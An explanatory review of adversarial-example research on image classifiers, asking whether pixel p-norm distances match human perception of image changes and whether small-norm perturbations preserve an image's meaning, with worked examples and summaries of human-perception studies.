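# Do p-norm distances match human visual similarity, and are non-robust image features semantic?

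## What do p-norms measure, and why did they come to stand for what people see?

Image classifiers are programs, now mostly neural networks, that sort pictures into categories such as "panda" or "stop sign". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture's pixels could make an accurate network put it in the wrong category, even though it looked the same to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues expected there to be more than 8,000 papers on adversarial examples and defences against them by 2024.

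Most studies in that literature measure how much a picture has changed, nearly always with a p-norm, a formula that combines the changes in all the pixel values into a single number. Researchers commonly treat a small p-norm as a sign that the two pictures would look alike to people. They also use p-norms to classify the patterns that networks rely on, calling a useful pattern "non-robust" if a change with a small p-norm can make it unreliable. If p-norms match human vision poorly, people might still be able to see or make sense of a non-robust pattern.

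### From a picture to a distance

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with one value for red, one for green and one for blue. The values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An image can then be written as a list of these values. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, so each photograph is a list of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers.

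Subtracting the original list from the altered one gives the perturbation, δ, which has one entry for every value in the image. The common ways of measuring its size are these:

- The 0-"norm" is the number of entries of δ that are not zero.
- The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|.
- The 2-norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The general p-norm is (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).
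- The ∞-norm is the largest single |δᵢ|, which is what the general formula approaches as p grows.

The 0-"norm" is not a true norm, because doubling every change would double a true norm but doesn't change the count. For p between 0 and 1, the general formula gives only a quasi-norm. Levine (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, remarked that researchers had studied attacks for p = 0, 1, 2 and ∞ extensively but had yet to consider attacks for p between 0 and 1 thoroughly.

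The choice of p determines how much a few large changes count relative to many small ones. Suppose one perturbation changes a single value by 1 and another changes a hundred values by 0.1 each. The second is ten times as large as the first under the 1-norm (10 against 1), the same size under the 2-norm, and a tenth as large under the ∞-norm. No p-norm depends on where the changes fall or on their signs, so shuffling the entries of δ around the image leaves every p-norm the same.

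For example, suppose a 4 by 4 grey-scale picture has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating black (0) and white (1). Sliding the stripes sideways by one pixel, so that a new stripe enters at one edge as another leaves at the opposite edge, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 16 values change by 1, so the 2-norm distance between the two pictures is √16 = 4, the largest possible for images of this size and range. If the stripes instead stay in place and every value changes by only 0.03, with the black pixels getting lighter and the white ones darker, the distance is √(16 × 0.03²) = 0.12. A third version of the picture is a uniform mid-grey of 0.5.

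| Change to the striped image | 0-"norm" | 1-norm | 2-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the stripes by one pixel | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Change every value by 0.03 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Replace the stripes with mid-grey | 16 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |

A viewer would probably notice nothing different in the 0.03 version, where the black is slightly lighter and the white slightly darker. They might notice the shift if the original and shifted pictures alternated on a screen, but would describe both as the same stripes. Under the 2-norm, the second change is more than thirty times as large as the first, and shifting the stripes is twice as large a change as erasing them.

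One-pixel stripes are an extreme case, since most photographs vary more gently from one pixel to the next, but p-norms overstate small shifts in photographs too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving a whole image by one pixel is a subtle change to people but, for most images, a large one in any p-norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) makes the same complaint about slight rotations, and adds that p-norms give the pixels along an object's outline no more weight than any others.

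### Attacks within a budget

The early case for the ∞-norm came from how cameras and image files store light. A file with 8 bits per value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that a sensible classifier should therefore not respond to changes below that precision. But networks do respond to such small changes, and in the paper's demonstration, a perturbation with an ∞-norm of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in the file after the network rescales its input, changed a network's classification of a photograph of a panda.

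Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the n values in an input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The ∞-norm of the change is still only ε, but the effect grows with the number of values. For an image of 268,203 values, with ε at 0.007 and weights averaging 0.01 in size, the total moves by almost 19. Random noise of the same norm moves the total far less, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. The paper argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

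Most later work sets the attack up as a constrained optimisation. The attacker receives an image x with correct label y, and a norm budget ε, the largest norm that the perturbation may have. All the images within that distance of x make up its norm ball. The attacker then tries to solve:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, which is high when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) wrote out an equivalent approach, which instead looks for the smallest ‖δ‖ that produces any misclassification.

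Goodfellow and colleagues took one step towards the maximum. They computed how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moved every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, the standard method since then, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside the ball after each one. With an ∞-norm budget, this means reducing any pixel change larger than ε to ε.

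The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of, or alongside, the originals. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most researchers now use, with one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation finds the worst perturbation in the ball for each training image, and the outer one adjusts the network to keep its average loss on those worst cases low. A network trained this way is called a robust network, and one trained only on unaltered images is called a standard network.

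Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Ideally, it would count only images on which no perturbation in the ball succeeds, but computing that exactly is intractable in general. Any list of attacks therefore gives only an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that standardizes these measurements with a fixed set of four attacks and fixed budgets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the budget is 8/255 in the ∞-norm (about 0.03, as in the stripe example) or 0.5 in the 2-norm. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it is 4/255 in the ∞-norm.

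The two CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in the ∞-norm and 0.5 in the 2-norm, allow different changes. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of about 1.7, more than three times the 2-norm budget. The 2-norm budget allows an attacker to change every value by roughly 2/255, or to change a single value by half its range, which the ∞-norm budget forbids.

Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogues 98 networks for the same test. The most robust of them reaches 75.28%, and it classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best standard network. For the 30 ImageNet networks in the catalogue, mean robust accuracy at 4/255 is 46.69%. After almost a decade of work, the most robust network on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, still fails on about a quarter of the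 images. How serious that is depends largely on what the perturbation budget is supposed to represent.

### Unnoticed, or still the same thing

Researchers have relied on the norm ball to guarantee either that nobody will notice a change or that the correct label stays the same, often without saying which. Gilmer and colleagues separated the two in their list of what an attacker might need, calling them "indistinguishable" and "content-preserving" perturbations. Their example of a content-preserving perturbation is a pirated broadcast of a boxing match, which the pirate crops or re-films to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see that the picture has been altered, but they don't mind because it still shows the match they wanted to watch.

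If nobody can tell two pictures apart, nobody can sensibly give them different labels, so an unnoticed change also preserves the label. A noticeable change can preserve the label too, and the two guarantees may require very different perturbation budgets. Whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and, as Gilmer and colleagues stressed, on whether they have any reason to look for differences. The label depends on the categories as well. A change that could never turn a ship into a frog might blur the difference between two breeds of terrier.

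Both guarantees appear in the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. They call the panda's perturbation "imperceptibly small". For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which is a change anyone can see. They justify this budget in a footnote on the grounds that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

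*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) based its definition of robustness on the second guarantee. Under that definition, a classifier is not robust at an image if its answer changes somewhere in a region where a human observer's would not. For near-binary images such as MNIST digits, the paper estimated that a perturbation with an ∞-norm up to about 0.1 safely leaves the true class unchanged. It also measured the average 2-norm needed to turn a training image into one of the opposite class, which gives a yardstick for judging whether a perturbation is small. It noted that the original 2013 work called its perturbations small enough without deriving a threshold.

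By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the perturbations in new papers were usually large enough to see. Croce and colleagues therefore justified the leaderboard's perturbation budgets on the grounds that the true label "should stay the same" throughout the ball. But the word "imperceptible" remained in use. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, open by describing the CIFAR-10 problem as one of "imperceptible perturbations". A few sentences later, they attribute a human error rate of about 10% to attacked images that no longer fit their labels, which implies that the perturbations in those images are visible.

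### Why norms, and on what evidence

P-norms are practical to use. An attack may need to compare images thousands of times, which is too many comparisons to ask of a person, but a computer can calculate a p-norm almost instantly. Salamati and colleagues observed that people are also better at choosing which of several images looks closest to the original than at estimating the difference as a number. A ranking gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Norm balls suit gradient methods well because returning an image to the ball after it has left takes only a line or two of code.

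Norms also make it possible to prove that a classifier is robust. Mangal and colleagues call a classifier F locally robust at x when F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. This definition is exact, and for some networks a program can verify that it holds. Suppose the gap between a network's top two scores can never shrink by more than K per unit of norm, and the gap on a given image is m. Then no perturbation with a norm below m/K can change the network's answer, no matter what attacks are invented later. Such a guarantee is appealing in a field where, by Gilmer and colleagues' count, three papers had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than first reported.

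"Looks the same to a person" has no comparable definition. One could train a second network to judge similarity, but Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker might fool both networks, and that a proof that relied on the second network would therefore be useless.

These reasons make norms convenient, but they are not evidence that norms match perception, and few researchers seem to have looked for any. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, measured perturbations with pixel p-norms. Of those 27, 20% assumed a good match with human perception without offering evidence, 50% used p-norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification. The survey is small and reported in only two sentences, with rounded percentages, but it covers papers that other researchers were reading and copying, which is where such a habit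 would come from. Some of the researchers who set the pattern acknowledged its limits. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity", called the ∞-norm ball a natural notion, and left more comprehensive notions to future research.

### The ball as a minimal test

Many researchers who use norm balls would reply that they never meant them as a theory of vision. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small p-norm perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient", and Mangal and colleagues call it a minimal requirement. If ε is so small that every image in the ball plainly deserves the same label as the original, a classifier that changes its answer inside the ball is wrong. The ball leaves out many other harmless changes, such as the shifted stripes, but passing the test was never supposed to show that a classifier handles those.

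I find no fault with the logic of this, which is worth more than the critics sometimes allow.

It requires the norm to match human judgment only in that images a small distance apart must have the same label; images far apart may or may not share one. Mangal and colleagues add that the tools also work for other kinds of change. For instance, the rotations of an image do not form a norm ball in pixel space, but researchers can bound the angle of rotation and reuse many of the same tools.

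Critics have questioned whether the minimal test deserves so much attention. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Borji argues that years spent on tiny perturbations have kept researchers tied to families of networks that may never cope with rotation, blur or occlusion, and that a better definition would count any change that leaves the correct label the same. Neither objection shows that a network can fail the minimal test and still be a good classifier.

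The condition on ε is the bigger problem. The defence works only if the label holds throughout the ball, and the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that it sometimes doesn't at 8/255, the most commonly used budget. A smaller budget would fix this but make the test easier.

The defence also does not support every conclusion its users draw from it. Mangal and colleagues describe an adversarial perturbation as "semantically meaningless by construction", and conclude that a network which responds to one must have learned an ill-conceived concept. But the construction limits only the size of the perturbation. For example, making the columns of a plain grey 4-by-4-pixel picture alternately lighter and darker by 0.03 adds a set of stripes. This change has a 2-norm of 0.12, and its ∞-norm is within the CIFAR-10 budget.

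## Are changes of equal norm equally noticeable?

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change along a given direction that an observer reports seeing. If some p-norm matched perception, all just-noticeable changes to a picture would have the same norm, whichever pixels they altered. In 2019, Sen and colleagues tested this for every p above 0 with a single experiment.

### One test for every p

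Sen and colleagues first stated the usual assumption as a testable claim. Under this claim, a single value p* applies to all pictures, and each picture x₀ has its own threshold r(x₀). A typical observer, one with the population's median perception, notices a change to x₀ exactly when the p*-norm of the change is at least r(x₀).

Since p can be any number, nobody could test the values one by one. The experiment avoids the problem by using a special kind of perturbation. Pick s of the values in a picture and change each of them by the same amount a, upwards if the value is below 128 and downwards otherwise, so that none leaves the range from 0 to 255. The norm of this change is

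(aᵖ + aᵖ + … + aᵖ)^(1/p) = (s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

If two such perturbations of one picture alter the same number of values, s^(1/p) is the same for both, so their norms are equal only if their values of a are equal. If both perturbations are just noticeable, the claim therefore requires them to have the same a, whatever p and the threshold are. For any finite p, the claim also implies that a perturbation that alters more values should become noticeable at a smaller a.

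The pictures were a panda, a macaw and a cat, all used in earlier papers on attacks. For each picture, Sen and colleagues prepared ten directions of change. Eight had the special form and changed anywhere from a single red value to all 268,203 values in the picture. The other two pointed from the original towards attacked versions of it, one made with Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack and one with projected gradient descent.

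Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of 34 trials, a participant started from the original picture and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the change by one step, or the left arrow key to weaken it. They submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original, and could give up if they still saw no difference at a = 128. Four trials tested attention by suddenly adding heavy noise at step 20. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 participants who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

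### What people noticed

| Picture | Change | Values altered (s) | Median a when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red values of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | A square in the centre | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

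The two changes to the cat have the same s, so every p-norm predicts the same a, but people noticed the change around the eyes much sooner. On the panda, they noticed a change to all three colours sooner than a change to red alone. If the claim were true, gaps this wide would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments for the cat and once in 5,000 for the panda. Either result is enough to reject the claim for every p.

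The changes around the cat's eyes may have been more noticeable because people look at eyes, or because those altered pixels were close together while the others were scattered. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. Under either explanation, p-norms cannot capture the difference because they ignore pixel position.

In the last pair, altering nearly nine times as many values made the change harder to notice. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. Changing the whole picture adds no such edge and mostly lowers the contrast a little, as in the version of the striped picture where every value changed by 0.03.

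The commonly used norms also failed to match human perception when Sen and colleagues tested them individually. On the panda, the single-step attack became noticeable at a median 1-norm of 1,068,581, about 120 times the figure for the scattered three-colour dots. On the macaw, the just-noticeable 2-norm was about 1,049 for projected gradient descent and 4,402 for a change to the whole picture. On the cat, the just-noticeable ∞-norm was 35 for a small rectangle and 12 for a larger square. The 0-"norm" is the same at a = 1 as at a = 128, but people noticed most of the changes only once a was large enough.

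The 1-norm figure for the single-step attack also indicates roughly how visible the attack is in absolute terms. Averaged over 268,203 values, it is a change of just under 4 levels out of 255, which is about the budget researchers commonly use for ImageNet. Half of the participants had noticed the attack by the time the change reached that size.

### Is the 3-norm the best approximation?

A norm that is wrong in principle might still be a useful approximation. Sen and colleagues reasoned that a good distance should be nearly constant across all the just-noticeable versions of a picture, so they looked for the distance that varied least. Different distances come in different units. To compare them, they divided each distance ρ by the size of the original picture under the same measure, which is its distance from an all-black picture, and then took the standard deviation:

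std( ρ(x, x₀) / ρ(x₀, 0) )

The 3-norm had the lowest score of all the measures they tried.

However, this division does not put the distances on a common scale. As p rises, just-noticeable changes grow relative to the picture's norm, and the standard deviation of their relative sizes tends to grow too. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean distance would remove this effect. The four panda medians in the table above are enough for a rough comparison. The right-hand column below imitates the original criterion, using an all-white picture of the same size in place of the panda.

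| Norm | Standard deviation ÷ mean distance | Standard deviation ÷ norm of a white picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1.56 | 1.57% |
| 2-norm | 0.95 | 1.34% |
| 3-norm | 0.49 | 1.04% |
| 4-norm | 0.39 | 1.11% |
| 5-norm | 0.43 | 1.51% |
| ∞-norm | 0.79 | 8.06% |

The 3-norm does best in the right-hand column, and the 4-norm does best once the scale is removed. Four medians from one picture cannot establish that 4 is the better exponent, especially as they leave out both attacks. But the choice between 3 and 4 clearly depends on the measure used, and both do better than the 1-, 2- and ∞-norms in both columns.

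Squaring a distance also changes its score on this criterion, even though it does not change which pictures are equally far from the original or which are farther. On the same four medians, the square of the 2-norm scores 0.06%, far better than the 3-norm. The criterion is therefore a poor way to compare p-norms with other kinds of distance.

Sen and colleagues also tested whether each of three other distances was equal for two just-noticeable changes to the same picture, and all three failed. The earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one picture's collection of pixel values into the other's. It was far larger for a just-noticeable change to the whole cat picture than for one to a small rectangle. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure, differed between two just-noticeable changes to the panda picture. The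 third distance, the difference between a network's internal responses to the two pictures, had a median on the macaw of 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. The larger value is unsurprising, since projected gradient descent is an attack designed to change that network's responses.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Three pictures are enough to refute a claim about all pictures, but they provide little evidence about how poorly norms match human judgments of similarity on a typical photograph, or which p is best in general.

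Participants used their own screens at whatever distance they liked, so the absolute thresholds are uncertain. The comparisons are more reliable because each participant judged both changes on the same screen. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as noticeable. They watched each change grow and could return to the original. Someone checking pictures for attacks would often have only the altered version, so their thresholds would probably be higher.

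A laboratory experiment two years earlier avoided several of these problems. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, showed observers a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and asked which looked more distorted. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and they defined the threshold as the distortion strength at which an observer was right 75% of the time. Each distortion had the form α × û, where û is a direction with a 2-norm of 1, so the threshold value of α is the 2-norm of a distortion at threshold. If the 2-norm matched perception, the threshold would be the same for every direction û.

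*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) calls it "essentially impossible" to measure human sensitivity to even a moderately dense sample of the directions in which an image can change. Berardino and colleagues used models of vision to pick the most informative directions to test. A model turns the pixel list x into a list of responses f(x), with some random noise. Let A be the matrix of slopes that describes how each response changes with each pixel value, and let J = AᵀA. A small step of size α in direction û then moves the responses by α√(ûᵀJû). The model predicts that the eigenvector of J with the largest eigenvalue is the most noticeable distortion and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the least noticeable. The predicted ratio of their thresholds is the square root of the ratio of the eigenvalues. The 2-norm implicitly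 assumes a model that copies the pixels. All the eigenvalues of that model are equal, so it predicts that changes of equal size are equally noticeable in every direction.

Berardino and colleagues measured detection thresholds for distortions of six photographs, with 10 observers for one set of models and 19 for another. The thresholds depended strongly on the direction of the distortion. Simple models of the early visual system with local gain control produced the widest gaps between the least and most noticeable distortions. Local gain control divides each response by the average brightness or contrast around it, so these models are less sensitive to a change in a busy part of a picture than to the same change in a plain part.

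### Why visibility depends on the pattern and its surroundings

Vision scientists measure how fine a pattern is in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes in one degree of the visual field, which is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 measures of image and video quality with human data on such patterns. People are best at seeing faint patterns of 2 to 4 cycles per degree on a plain background, and need more contrast to see coarser or finer ones. Simple pixel-by-pixel measures respond equally to all these patterns.

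On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, this peak corresponds to stripes that repeat every 15 to 30 pixels. Stripes one pixel wide have a frequency of 30 cycles per degree, which people can see only at a much higher contrast. If the viewer leans in or enlarges the picture, the stripes look wider and may become visible, although the file and all its norms stay the same.

Most changes to photographs fall on a textured background, and texture can hide a pattern added on top of it, an effect called masking. In the experiments that Hammou and colleagues drew on, once the texture itself was visible, the stronger it was, the more contrast observers needed to see the added pattern. But a low-contrast, barely visible grating makes an added pattern easier to see if the two line up.

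Norms cannot reflect masking, because they depend only on the perturbation, not on the picture underneath. The same noise has the same norm in a clear sky as in grass. The claim that Sen and colleagues tested allows the threshold to be higher for a busy picture than for a plain one, but not to vary between regions of the same picture. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) criticises norm budgets on these grounds. Its method for hiding a signal in a picture makes larger changes where the local contrast is high, and accounts for people's greater sensitivity to shifts in red and green than in blue.

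Colour and masking explain a good part of the 2019 results, though probably not all. The kind of structure that a change disturbs may also contribute. *MAME* (2025) altered images along features taken from different layers of a neural network, and found the point at which observers could just detect each change. Although the changes at this point were all equally noticeable, the pixel differences were larger when the changes followed the simple features of the network's early layers.

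The mismatch is worse for faint patterns than for strong ones. Hammou and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan, who asked people to match the apparent contrast of coarse and fine patterns. The matches depended heavily on how fine the pattern was when the patterns were faint, but hardly at all when they were strong. A measure that ignores fineness is therefore roughly right for plainly visible patterns but wrong near the threshold of visibility, where an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to work.

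### What ratings of distorted pictures add

Engineers working on image compression and transmission debated a version of this problem long before adversarial examples. Their standard measure was the mean squared error, ‖δ‖₂²/n, which is the square of the 2-norm divided by the number of values, so for images of the same size, changes with equal mean squared errors also have equal 2-norms. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) criticizes this measure for ignoring the image being changed and, like every p-norm, the position and sign of the changes. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) shows a well-known test photograph distorted in several ways, with almost identical mean squared errors but drastically different visible quality.

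Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, reviewed the case for and against the measure. They told readers that powerful, easy-to-use alternatives existed, but they warned against switching blindly to any one of them and did not conclude that engineers should drop mean squared error.

This older work mostly concerns distortions that people can see. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) reported that no study had systematically assessed quality measures on distortions at or below the threshold of visibility. A norm could work well for ranking visibly distorted images and still be useless for predicting whether anyone will notice an attack.

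Something like this may have happened in the first public database of rated adversarial images. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each, which gave 360 images. In a controlled laboratory, 18 people saw each image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with the three usual norms and fifteen measures of image quality.

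| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings | Linear correlation after curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion, the best quality measure | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| 2-norm | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| 0-"norm" | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| ∞-norm | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that p-norms are unsuitable for measuring the visibility of attacks. Their data support this for the ∞-norm, which researchers in this field use most, but not for the 2-norm. By rank correlation, only one of the fifteen quality measures beat the 2-norm. The peak signal-to-noise ratio tied with it. That ratio is 10 × log₁₀(D²/MSE), where D is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error, so it always puts pictures of the same size in exactly the same order as the 2-norm. The two differ in the last column because the fitted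 curve suits one scale better than the other, not because either measure captures more about human vision.

The 2-norm's score of 0.958 does not contradict the findings of Sen and colleagues either. The 360 images ran from invisible changes to severe damage, so any measure that rises with the strength of an attack would track the ratings fairly well. All six attacks also use the network's gradients, and none adds a box or recolours an eye. Such correlations can also be misleading. Berardino and colleagues trained a generic network on human quality ratings, and it reached a correlation of 0.86 on new pictures, against 0.82 for their fullest model of the early visual system. Yet the network was much worse than that model at predicting which distortions people would detect.

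To test the 1-norm, Salamati and colleagues showed 20 people up to 20 altered versions of a small picture at a time and asked them to pick the five closest to the original. Across ten pictures, an individual's choices differed from the group average by 0.73 picks, while the five versions closest in 1-norm differed from it by 1.18. The 1-norm therefore matched the group less closely than a typical member did, but it still matched nearly four of the five picks.

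### Detection at the usual budgets

Several recent studies asked people to spot attacks at the ∞-norm budgets that researchers use. The largest, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), showed 330 online participants 50 photographs of birds each, one at a time, and asked whether someone had altered the picture. Participants did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but identified a majority of the attacked pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful.

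The participants saw examples of attacked pictures before the survey, and each bird appeared in five versions during it, so they could compare the versions from memory. But unlike participants in most of the other experiments, they did not have the original beside the altered picture.

Other pictures and attacks give lower figures at the same budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from imitating a person's face. With 30 pairs of original and altered portraits per budget, participants were right 61% of the time at 8/255 and 35% at 4/255. The paper treats the 35% as chance performance, but guessing between two pictures would give 50%, so the result is a little odd. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) asked people to separate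 unaltered pictures from ones altered by its own attack on models that handle both pictures and text. Participants flagged 27.4% of the attacked pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

These studies used different pictures, tasks and participants, so the attacks are only one possible reason for the differences. The 2026 paper also includes a cleaner comparison of four attacks at the same budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw ten pictures from every attack. The researchers told them that half of the 40 pictures were altered, though all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, the percentages show only which attacks were more visible than others, not how often people would notice them unprompted.

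## Does a small norm guarantee that an image keeps its meaning?

Researchers now justify most norm budgets by claiming that a change within the budget doesn't change the correct label, so whether people would still put the altered picture in the same category matters more than whether they notice the change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the usual assumption into two conditions. A small norm is necessary for similarity if every picture that people find similar to the original lies within the budget. Otherwise, attacks and defences overlook some harmless changes. A small norm is sufficient if every picture within the budget is similar to the original. If some aren't, researchers may be training networks to ignore changes that matter.

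### Harmless changes outside the budget

Small rotations and shifts show that an image can keep its meaning even when the norm of the change is large. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height. Sharif and colleagues measured the distances from the originals for two of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse that still look much like the originals. For both, the 2-norm was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the leaderboard's budget of 0.5, and the ∞-norm was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

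Engstrom and colleagues combined 31 angles with 25 shifts to find the worst case for each picture. They counted a picture as correctly classified only if the network got all 775 versions right.

| Data | Network | Unaltered | One random version | Worst of 775 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Robust | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
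| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training within an ∞-norm ball gave the robust networks almost no protection, and on MNIST the robust network did far worse than the standard one. The errors are not explained by rotation pushing a picture's corners out of the frame. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to keep the whole picture in view, a standard CIFAR-10 network still got only 6.55% of pictures right in the worst case.

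*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested a change that, unlike a 30-degree tilt, hardly anyone would notice. It cut a 224-pixel square out of a 256-pixel picture, then moved the square by one pixel. The networks tested were DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, both trained on enormous collections of pictures. At least one such move changed the label for 6.5% of pictures with DINOv2 and 14.6% with OpenCLIP. For around 40% of pictures, a one-pixel move also changed which of 1,300 other pictures from the same class was the closest match in the network's internal representation. This test is stricter because several pictures of one class may match almost equally well.

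These failures do not undermine the defence of norm balls as a minimal test, which only requires a small norm to be sufficient.

### Small changes that alter the category

In the slides for *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. One 7 and one 9 differed in only 91 of their 784 pixels, with a 2-norm distance of 3.21. Under the 0-, 1- and 2-norms, such pairs were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The ∞-norm did better on this comparison, since the 7 and the 9 were 0.996 apart, almost the maximum.

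Sharif and colleagues tested all but the 1-norm on people. They recruited 399 participants in the United States and asked each to sort 25 small pictures into ten categories. They ran a separate study for each norm, with three groups of participants. One group saw unaltered pictures, and another saw pictures altered by ordinary attacks, designed to fool only a network. The third saw pictures with changes of about the same norm that were designed to mislead people as well. The researchers measured whether people still chose the original category, whereas Sen and colleagues had studied when a change first becomes noticeable.

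For the 0-"norm", a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible while checking the network's prediction. For the other two norms, a program attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, using SSIM to control how they looked. It favoured a high SSIM for attacks on the network alone and a low SSIM for attacks on people.

| Norm | Pictures | Size of change | Unaltered | Aimed at the network only | Aimed at people too |
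|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-"norm" | MNIST | 4.5–4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ∞-norm | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

*The last three columns give the share of answers that matched the original label.*

Changing about 35 pixels in an image of a digit made participants choose the wrong digit nearly every time, and they rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5. The network-only attacks changed slightly more pixels but did not reduce people's accuracy.

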